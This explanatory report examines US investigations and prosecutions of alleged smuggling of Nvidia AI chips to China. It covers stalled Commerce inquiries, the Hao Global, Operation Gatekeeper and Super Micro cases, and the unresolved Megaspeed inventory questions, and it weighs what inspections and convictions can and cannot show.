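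The account comes from four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) relays more of what they said. One spoke of "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies, which Commerce cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Investigators grew so frustrated that they took cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered in cases "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

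The sources are anonymous, and the figure of 50 or 60 comes from only one of them, but other reporting is consistent with their account. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), described a months-long inquiry into Megaspeed that came to "a sudden halt". The Washington Examiner reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist for months but that Commerce "has the pen".

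Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), the Times also reported that the Megaspeed case later moved to the Justice Department, which has not confirmed an investigation. If the case did move, it continued after Commerce's inquiry ended, and anyone who counted only Commerce's files would wrongly treat it as over.

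BIS reported 162 indictments in calendar 2025, up from 112 the year before, and much larger penalties. These figures don't contradict the insiders, because they cover all goods and often come from investigations that began years earlier. A settlement with Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025.

Nobody outside the government knows how many of the stalled inquiries concerned real smuggling. Some were probably false leads, and Nvidia may have been able to explain some of the suspicious sales, since it knows its customers better than investigators do. But the public record would show an inquiry, no charges and no explanation whether officials dropped a case for one of these reasons or for another. The stalled inquiries therefore belong with the unresolved cases, whatever their status in BIS's files.

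The Super Micro case also began at Commerce, according to a former law enforcement official, who suggested that investigators bring in a partner only when they are "really stopped up". BIS now presents the case as one of its successes and says it co-led the investigation. Prosecutors have charged a Super Micro co-founder over $2.5 billion of servers. He denies the charges. If the insiders are right, the case might have been closed unresolved, as others were, had agents not gone to the FBI.

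## How investigators turned suspicion into proof

The public learns almost nothing about inquiries that stall, but prosecutions produce affidavits, pleas and court orders. In the AI chip cases, investigators have relied heavily on messages, payments and people who talked. In the best-documented case, shipping records helped most once agents knew whose shipments to look up.

For a criminal complaint or an indictment, the government has to show only probable cause, a reasonable basis for thinking that someone committed a crime, while a conviction at trial requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Unless a defendant has pleaded guilty, everything below about what he did is an allegation.

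### The baseboards stopped in Atlanta

Alan Hsu, a businessman near Houston, founded the company Hao Global in 2014. According to Covering Katy News, the company was inactive until October 2024, when it began buying AI chips while operating from a vacant office suite. The Wire China identified the seller as Lenovo but found no sign in the court papers that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

The first deal worked. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the customer was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. The baseboards left for Singapore on 25 November 2024 with papers describing them as "Computer Servers", then went on to Hong Kong.

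For the second deal, Hsu used a different story, telling Lenovo that an AI company in Thailand would use the baseboards. Exporters didn't need a license to send these chips to Thailand at the time, so the sale would have been lawful if the story had been true. On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards, an order worth $55.6 million. The order had three parts, starting with 32 baseboards.

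On 24 February, BIS agents stopped the 32 baseboards in Atlanta. Court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* mention "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", but it isn't clear whether this first alerted the agents. They may have had a tip, or already known about Hsu's first shipment.

A wrong description on an export filing is weak evidence of diversion, because honest exporters also misclassify goods. Even a deliberate lie, which is a crime, doesn't show that the goods are going to China. An exporter might lie to save time on paperwork for a real Thai customer.

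The payments were much harder to reconcile with the Thai story. Fortune Global's transfer matched Hsu's deposit to the dollar, which suggested that a Hong Kong company was paying for chips supposedly meant for Thailand. A Hong Kong firm can lawfully pay for a Thai data center, so some doubt remained. But Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the United States unless he got a license. On 10 October 2025, he and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the US Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. The court set his sentencing for February 2026.

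Hsu's guilty plea is strong evidence, though it came with a cooperation agreement that could shorten his sentence. The agreement gives more reason to doubt anything he says about other people than what he admitted about himself.

Covering Katy News describes the Atlanta shipment as 32 chips, but The Wire China and CyberScoop describe it as baseboards, which could hold 256 chips. At the order's average price, they were worth almost $6 million.

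On 14 March, 18 days after the detention, Hao Global continued the scheme by scheduling another pickup from Lenovo's distribution center. Either BIS didn't yet know enough to stop Hsu, or it was waiting to see where the chips would go.

Hsu agreed to buy 7,032 chips for $160 million, the figure used in headlines, but he paid about $53 million. Investigators think about $50 million worth reached China, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). At Hsu's average price, that would be roughly 2,200 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek reported using to train V3, but the buyers may have spread them across many sites. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) noted that prosecutors didn't speculate about what anyone was doing with the chips. So the case is good evidence of diversion,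 but we can learn very little from it about AI development.

### What agents found in New Jersey

After Atlanta, Hsu began sending chips through warehouses around New York. Prosecutors later charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over goods that agents found there, in an investigation they call Operation Gatekeeper. Gong owned a technology company in Brooklyn, and Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data center company. Two BIS agents set out the evidence in separate sworn statements, both titled *Criminal Complaint*. Fox (2025) covers the case against Yuan, and O'Neill (2025) covers the case against Gong.

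The breakthrough seems to have come from a person's tip. On 10 May 2025, agents learned that pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse were supposedly bound for China, and that day they interviewed a representative of the logistics company that leased the warehouse. Neither complaint names the original source of the tip. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that somebody had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart".

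The tip alone proved little. The chips were still in New Jersey, and nobody needs a license to move chips between American warehouses. The logistics company's orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents.

Two days later, an undercover agent visited the warehouse and watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with new ones for "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't seem to exist. When he asked why, one of them said it was for "export purposes" and then didn't want to discuss it. By the next day, the boxes had labels that read "Adapter Group". Agents removed the goods, worth about $30 million.

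Agents looked up the New York shipping company that handled the warehouse's pallets and found that it had been submitting export filings for "adapter" parts since 12 March. The filings gave a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination, claimed that no license was required and left the product's classification blank. On their own, they described ordinary computer parts going to Canada, but the freshly relabeled H200s made them look like a record of earlier smuggling.

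Agents also found a March bill of lading for three pallets going to Fortune Global in Hong Kong. The invoice was for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Nobody had inspected those pallets, so Fox wrote only that agents "believe" they contained Nvidia chips. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the boxes that agents opened.

The people waiting for the New Jersey goods thought that the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered him $1 million for their return if a team could inspect them first. Agents watched the inspection on 27 May, and the money arrived in a bank account that the government had set up. An honest owner might also pay to recover $30 million of chips, though most would call the police. The inspectors' paperwork is harder to explain innocently, because it listed 91 H200 baseboards and included photographs of Nvidia boards with SANDKYAN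 labels, so whoever wrote it knew what the "adapters" were.

Even this seizure may have included legitimate goods. On one pallet, agents found an invoice for 100 H200s that an Australian company had bought, with Australia as the final destination. In a later document about how to explain the goods to BIS, the alleged smugglers described 100 H200 cards as "belonging to another owner". These are probably the same cards. It is unclear from the complaints whether the Australian buyer was another front or a real customer whose chips had ended up in the wrong warehouse.

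### What Gong and Yuan knew

Proof that chips were headed to China doesn't show that everyone who handled them knew it. The evidence against Gong and Yuan comes mainly from group chats and from people who worked for them.

Gong allegedly used a chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses" to hire the workers and tell them where to go. One photograph in the chat listed shipping numbers that began with "SD". The delivery orders that agents got from the logistics company used the same format, which connected the messages to shipments from the warehouse. Agents later found Gong in another chat, named after Fortune Global's "label changing service".

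One of the workers told agents that Gong had never explained why they were changing the labels. The worker had guessed that "it was not a good thing" after seeing news videos about the export restrictions. He said this after agents had arrested him for entering the country illegally, so he had a reason to be helpful, but the chats and the undercover agent's visit support his account of the work. The evidence that Gong organized the relabeling therefore looks strong. Whether Gong knew that the chips were going to China depends more on inference, though it's hard to think of a good reason to disguise an H200 as an adapter.

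The case against Yuan is more ambiguous. Fox alleges that he joined the conspiracy on 21 May, eight days after agents took the New Jersey goods. He arranged for six people to inspect them. When somebody from the Chinese side asked him to make sure the inspectors didn't mention China, he answered "Alright."

After BIS openly detained the goods, Yuan asked his colleagues what Fortune Global had to do with them and wanted a reply "based on the facts". In June, he asked whether manipulating the documents wouldn't be "quite obvious". Prosecutors can present these questions as worry about getting caught, while his lawyers can argue that he had done a favor for his parent company's business partner and was now learning what it involved.

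An employee of Yuan's company was secretly helping the agents. He told them about another 85 chips, worth about $663,000, in the company's Virginia office. Someone in China had asked him to replace Nvidia's labels with false ones, and he asked a colleague whether he should reply. The colleague answered that Yuan did "not want that done" because there could be problems. The employee took this to mean that Yuan didn't want the false labels on the boxes. Read literally, it could also mean that Yuan didn't want him to reply in the chat.

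Without the employee, agents might have learned little from the paperwork for the 85 chips. They followed the boxes from Virginia to a warehouse in New Jersey, where the labels read "contactor controllers" and the packing slip named a company in Germany. After agents visited, the destination changed to Taiwan, and the new invoice described the chips as "PCIE Modules", a common type of computer part. A specialist who saw only the final papers would have had no obvious reason to connect them with Yuan's office or the earlier shipments to Canada.

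The document about explaining the goods to BIS is probably the most revealing evidence about the wider group. Its author wrote that a Colorado company in the paper trail was a shell that couldn't survive close scrutiny, and suggested building a simple website for it.

### The dispute over White House records

On 8 December 2025, the day prosecutors announced the Houston case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty. Lawyers for one of them argued that records of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence.

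Judge Kenneth Hoyt agreed in early June 2026 and ordered the Justice Department to hand over unpublished White House communications. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that he had indicated that failing to do so would justify dismissing the case. Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged. On 15 June, the planned start date of the trial, Hoyt delayed it and withdrew his demand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). No verdict or dismissal had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

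The defense argument seems legally weak. Nobody had a license to send these chips to China in spring 2025, and the January 2026 rule only made licenses easier to get. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that prosecutors still have to enforce the law as it stood at the time. The policy change could matter more to a jury, which might wonder why the government wants to imprison someone over chips that it now lets Nvidia sell. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that the president's comments hadn't changed the rules then in force.

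### An order that never shipped

In March 2026, prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng, who lives in Hong Kong, and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China through Thailand. No servers were shipped, so there was nothing to find in export records.

According to *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, from the US Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company in October 2023 and certified that they weren't going to China. Of these, 600 contained restricted chips. In January 2024, he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

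The seller became suspicious when English sent an email asking it to include Zheng and Kelly in a discussion about an upcoming compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai end user and couldn't, and the sale fell through. English allegedly tried again in April with a different Thai company and 500 servers, also without success.

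At that point, an honest explanation was still possible. A new Thai cloud company might have hired outsiders, including one with a business in China, to handle its purchase and then failed to answer the manufacturer's questions. Without further evidence, the order would have looked like any other sale that a cautious seller turned down.

Text messages made that explanation much less plausible. In June 2023, when Kelly said the seller needed more details about English's company, English allegedly replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China. Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because such references would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng allegedly answered that it was just talk and nobody could use it as evidence.

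### The cases in Florida and California

In November 2025, federal authorities arrested four men accused of shipping chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fortune (2025). One of the buyers on paper was Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say had never completed a real estate deal (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). This fits BIS's warning sign about buyers with no obvious need for AI chips, though a company can change its business without changing its name.

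The indictment also alleges $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and false statements about the chips' destination, according to the US Department of Justice. The transfers alone wouldn't prove the chips were bound for China, since a Chinese investor could have been paying for a data center in Malaysia. That explanation would be hard to believe if prosecutors can prove the false statements. The government also wants to confiscate 50 H200s that it says the men intended to export.

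The case against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whom agents arrested in California in August 2025, relies more visibly on shipping records. Their company in El Monte, ALX Solutions, started weeks after the October 2022 controls and booked 21 shipments over the next twenty months. Many went through Singapore or Malaysia, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories*, and the company declared them as ordinary video cards that needed no license. Many honest companies sell video cards to Southeast Asia, so the number of shipments and their route prove little unless investigators can show what was in the boxes or where they went next.

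A much larger California case came in October 2026. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (US Department of Justice, 2026) announced the arrest of a technology company's owner on three counts. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. If the charges are right, he moved more than 20 times the value of all 50 shipments that C4ADS documented.

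The table compares the cases with enough public detail. Apart from what Hsu admitted, the evidence is alleged.

| Case | What looked wrong | Possible innocent explanation | Stronger evidence | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | Misdescribed baseboards, supposedly for Thailand | A reseller's paperwork error | Matching payments, written acknowledgement of the rules, guilty pleas | Pleaded guilty October 2025 |
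| Gong, Houston | Tip about pallets in New Jersey | Hired to relabel goods without knowing why | Undercover visit, group chats, a worker's statement | Pleaded not guilty; judge delayed trial June 2026 |
| Yuan, Houston | Sent staff to inspect disguised chips | A favor for a business partner | Chats about hiding the link to China, a cooperating employee | Pleaded not guilty; judge delayed trial June 2026 |
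| Four men, Florida | A real estate company buying AI chips | A change of business | Payments from China, false destinations | Indicted November 2025 |
| Geng and Yang, El Monte | New company, 21 shipments of "video cards" | Ordinary video cards | Alleged false declarations | Arrested August 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Atlanta | Chinese contact on a Thai order, failed buyer check | A disorganized Thai start-up | Text messages about China and faked company details | Charged March 2026 |

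### Cases in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors have used fraud law. In early 2025, police there reportedly searched 22 premises and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers.

These figures don't show that only three of 22 leads were right. One suspect might have a home, an office and a warehouse, so the 22 premises don't represent 22 suspects. The six people who were arrested but not charged at first may have been innocent people, witnesses, or suspects against whom the police needed more evidence. Even convictions wouldn't prove that the servers reached China, because the alleged crime is lying to the suppliers about who would use them. Prosecutors could prove that without finding any of the servers.

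In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. A count of cases would record one diversion, while a count of servers would record 74 and exclude the 56 not known to have reached China.

### Why convictions can't give a false-lead rate

Suppose agents investigate 100 suspicious buyers, 40 of whom are smugglers. Prosecutors find strong enough evidence to charge 10 of the smugglers, and they win every case. If 90 of the buyers were smugglers and prosecutors still had strong enough evidence against only 10, there would again be ten convictions, even though the share of false leads would have fallen from 60 percent to 10 percent.

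Prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, and agencies rarely publish the inquiries they abandon. Even a perfect conviction rate therefore wouldn't show that the original flags were reliable.

Failed prosecutions wouldn't fill the gap either, because a smuggler could go free even though his chips reached China. A judge may exclude accurate evidence because of how agents obtained it. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases, including the one linked to Super Micro. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but didn't say which case the ruling came from.

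A false lead sometimes comes to light in court. *Closing Argument Following Franks Hearing on Motion to Suppress Evidence* (Muse, 2026) comes from an Alaska case about snow machines. Muse, a defense lawyer trying to keep evidence from a search out of the case, argued that the government opened its investigation because it mistakenly believed his client had broken export rules. If he is right, we know about the mistake only because prosecutors brought charges anyway, which led to the hearing.

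Charges can also follow after an inquiry appears to have ended. Commerce's inquiry into the Singapore company Megaspeed had reportedly stopped. On 8 December 2026, Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported a newly unsealed indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. The charges remain unproved, but they give anyone who had dismissed Megaspeed as a false lead reason to reconsider.

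Smugglers who end up in court are probably more careless than those who don't. A smuggler who never discusses China in writing leaves prosecutors much less evidence, so the known cases may not be typical of smuggling. These cases also can't show how many honest resellers looked as suspicious as Hao Global did in October 2024.

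## When an inspection clears goods that may be gone

Unlike an honest buyer under suspicion, who has every reason to complain, the people who know that cleared goods are gone will want to keep quiet. A false clearance therefore tends to come out only if other evidence turns up. Two AI chip cases are public in enough detail to show how one might happen. In the first, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors fake servers. In the second, Nvidia repeatedly vouched for Megaspeed, a customer that the US Justice Department is now investigating.

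### The copies in the warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges, so most of what follows is still an allegation.

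The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which it calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The paperwork was accurate up to the delivery to Company-1, so the sale would have looked ordinary in Super Micro's shipping records.

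Super Micro's compliance staff still had doubts, and as Company-1 bought more, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data center space for everything it was buying. A seller that followed BIS's advice to ask about power and space would have received a convincing answer.

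In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China and the defendants had set out thousands of non-working copies to deceive the compliance team. Some of the copies were on display again in December for a post-shipment verification by the Commerce Department. Sun and another broker had allegedly made them look like the real servers, with matching labels and serial numbers.

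A replica server with the right sticker would pass a serial number check, and advance notice of the visit gives a buyer time to prepare one. Switching on one of the replicas would have exposed it, but an inspector wouldn't expect a server in storage to be plugged in.

It isn't clear how many of these checks Company-1 passed. It must have satisfied Super Micro's internal reviews for a long time, since it bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. But prosecutors did not give the result of the August audit, and they described the December display only as an "attempt to pass" Commerce's inspection. The inspection worked if the officer recognized the copies, but if Commerce rated the check favorable, it would be the best-documented false clearance of AI chips so far.

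Prosecutors also didn't say how many real servers were involved. They valued Company-1's purchases at $2.5 billion, but the only amount they specifically said went to China was at least $510 million, from a few weeks in April and May 2025. That would buy about 1,700 eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, or about 1,000 at $500,000, which is probably closer to the price of the newer B200 machines in the case. Even 1,000 servers would hold 8,000 chips, four times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3, though the chips may have gone to many different buyers.

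An outsider who noticed that burst of sales couldn't have told whether it was a sign of smuggling, because honest buyers in Southeast Asia were also rushing to buy chips before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

### What gave the scheme away

When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not explain what had first led them to Company-1. The evidence they described came from outside the paperwork. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and the other broker preparing the copies. The defendants had also used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

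Investigators may already have known a lot when the Commerce officer arrived. On 8 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had been investigating for over a year, according to the department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). If so, the investigation probably began before the December 2025 inspection or at about the same time. The visit may have been more a chance to see what Company-1 would do than a test of whether the servers were there.

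Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). One was conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the March charges. The indictment accuses him of lying to the Commerce officer during the inspection. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew.

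Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). His lawyer had disclosed that Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce material for his defense. Chang is a fugitive.

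Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that the men deceived it and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. The company has an interest in this account because its liability depends largely on what it knew. But the allegations partly support it. The men are accused of using thousands of fake servers to fool the company's compliance team, which would have been unnecessary if that team had been in on the scheme.

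### How Megaspeed came under suspicion

Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore. In 2023 it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, and quickly bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. Most of the chips came through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington had sanctioned for aiding China's military. The $4.6 billion of imports that C4ADS cites is a later total.

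The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that only two employees were in Megaspeed's Singapore office when reporters visited on a weekday. A new company with enormous orders, Chinese roots and a nearly empty office would match several of BIS's warning signs. But a cloud company keeps its servers in data centers and doesn't need many people at headquarters.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two House committees in December 2026 that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). A lack of revenue is easy to excuse in a start-up, but the ownership is harder to excuse because a Chinese parent would have made Megaspeed a Chinese buyer. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed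 has no Chinese shareholders, while C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (November 2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

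The two departments issued this timeline after press reports that Commerce had stalled its inquiry, so they had a reason to portray steady progress. They didn't publish the June check's rating, and they said only that the check took place "at Megaspeed", which could mean the Singapore office, a data center or both. At least some of Megaspeed's computing capacity was in Malaysia, and agents who visited only the Singapore office could have questioned the chief executive without seeing a server.

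Nvidia's block looks like a reaction to the records request, but it doesn't show that Nvidia had found a violation. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia called the block voluntary and pointed out that BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent an "is informed" letter about it. A cautious seller might drop an innocent customer after a call from federal investigators. If the government had suspected Megaspeed since 2024 without formally warning Nvidia, it's also easier to believe that Nvidia didn't know of a problem.

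### What Nvidia saw, and what it didn't

The inquiry became public in October 2025. In mid-November, Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later, according to an account on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

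The later wording is weaker. If a customer had 50,000 chips, a company could fairly say it had found "substantially" all of them while 1,000 were still missing, enough to fill 125 servers.

Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. According to the Bloomberg report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw there. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the chips in storage made up the difference.

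Chips in storage could explain the whole gap if Megaspeed's buildings weren't ready. But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, and AI chips lose value quickly, so storing them that long would have been expensive. Seeing chips in a warehouse is also weaker evidence after the alleged Super Micro deception. Nothing public suggests that anyone showed Nvidia copies, but Nvidia did not say whether its staff had opened the boxes or switched anything on.

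Another batch of Blackwells reportedly arrived around November 2025, about five months after Nvidia had blocked further sales and shipments. The batch might have come from an old order or a reseller's stock, since Nvidia's partners, not Nvidia itself, supplied Megaspeed's servers. In that case, Nvidia's block didn't stop chips that were already further down the supply chain.

Data center capacity allows a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*, whose headline claims more than the evidence supports, reports that Bridge Data Centers ended Megaspeed's contract at a Malaysian site after the US inquiry began. Bridge gave Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts to another cloud company. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, not counting cooling, that would power about 6,800 servers, worth some $2.1 billion at $300,000 each. Running $4.6 billion of such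 servers would take over 150 megawatts.

So the Malaysian site could have held less than half of Megaspeed's reported imports. Megaspeed had other sites, though, and more expensive servers would need less power per dollar. The 68.4 megawatts may also include capacity that was reserved but not finished. Thairath Online reports that Bloomberg found a gap between the imports and Megaspeed's data center capacity but no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

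The end of the lease has made it harder to determine whether any servers at that site ever went to China. They would have had to be moved when Megaspeed left anyway, so finding none there today would not show that they had been smuggled or that they hadn't.

### How independent were Nvidia's checks?

Nvidia made money from these sales and wanted Washington to loosen export controls, so it had reasons to hope its visits would find nothing wrong. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. House investigators asked Teter whether he thought Jensen Huang had wanted him to talk to the US government about Megaspeed as a favor to Alice Huang. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed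 Interview* (2026).

This conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else repeat the count, but it isn't evidence that the count was wrong. The employees who walked through the data centers may have known nothing about the relationship and done their job properly.

Nvidia does not know where all of its chips end up. When the committees asked Teter whether Nvidia knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold, he answered "Every one? No" (Bardella, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap*). He also knew of no Nvidia checks inside China to confirm where the licensed H200s had gone, according to Evans (2026) in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*. Such checks matter even for lawful sales, because an approved buyer could pass its chips to one that Washington would have refused.

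Jensen Huang's own account soon became more cautious. In a statement prepared for House lawmakers on 1 December 2026, he wrote that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the Senate Banking Committee, he used the past tense, writing that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips but that recent media reports had raised additional questions.

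At the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang also said he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He had earlier said there was no evidence of any diversion. This was a big change in his position on smuggling in general, but he didn't admit anything about Megaspeed and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*).

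### What the police in Singapore found

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. Singapore has barred her from returning. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and that its business is "legitimate and lawful".

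Singapore's finding of no offence covers one person and one kind of offence, and the police haven't finished investigating the company. They were also asking whether somebody had lied about the purchases, which wouldn't establish where the servers went. A buyer could tell the truth when it orders servers and send them to China a year later, or lie to a supplier and keep every server in Malaysia.

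### The indictment that joins the two cases

Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the Chinese electronics executive named in the indictment of 8 December 2026, is a new defendant in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that he financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and helped coordinate their shipment to China. He allegedly used companies he controlled to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors also say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive, so the claims against him may not be tested at trial for a long time.

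The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. They will have to prove that Shao sent servers to China and that he was acting for Megaspeed, rather than just using its name or selling to some of the same customers.

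If the allegation is true, it could also explain how Nvidia's checks missed the problem. Nvidia said it had confirmed the location of chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed. Servers Shao's companies ordered would have had another buyer's name on the invoice. Nvidia's staff could have found every chip on their list while other chips, bought secretly for the same customer, went to China.

The indictment and the Bloomberg figures may therefore concern different servers. Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege about Shao, the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers could all have been in warehouses, as Nvidia maintained. Or the smuggled servers could account for some of the missing chips. Neither source should be treated as confirming the other.

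The indictment is now the best evidence for diversion, because prosecutors presumably have messages, payments or witnesses to support it. Sun's guilty plea is also evidence if he dealt with the same shipments, but that isn't known. The gap between imports and visible chips is a good reason to investigate, but much weaker as proof. The evidence against diversion includes Nvidia's visits, Megaspeed's denial, Bloomberg's failure to find a clear transfer and the absence of any charge against the company after two years of investigation. The absence of a charge is weaker evidence than it seems, since export cases often take four or five years.

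### What would settle it

An inspection shows only what was at the site the buyer presented on the day of the visit. The organizers of the alleged Super Micro scheme exploited both limits, because they knew the date in advance and could prepare the site. Even without staging anything, Megaspeed might have passed an inspection of one data center without anyone learning what was in another.

A much better test would match serial numbers to working machines on a given date. Investigators would start with a list from Nvidia and the server builders of every chip sold to the company, including through resellers and suspected front companies. Leaving out the suspected front companies would repeat the possible flaw in Nvidia's check. Investigators would then go to each site and read the identifiers stored in the chips of running machines, because a serial number sticker could be on an empty box.

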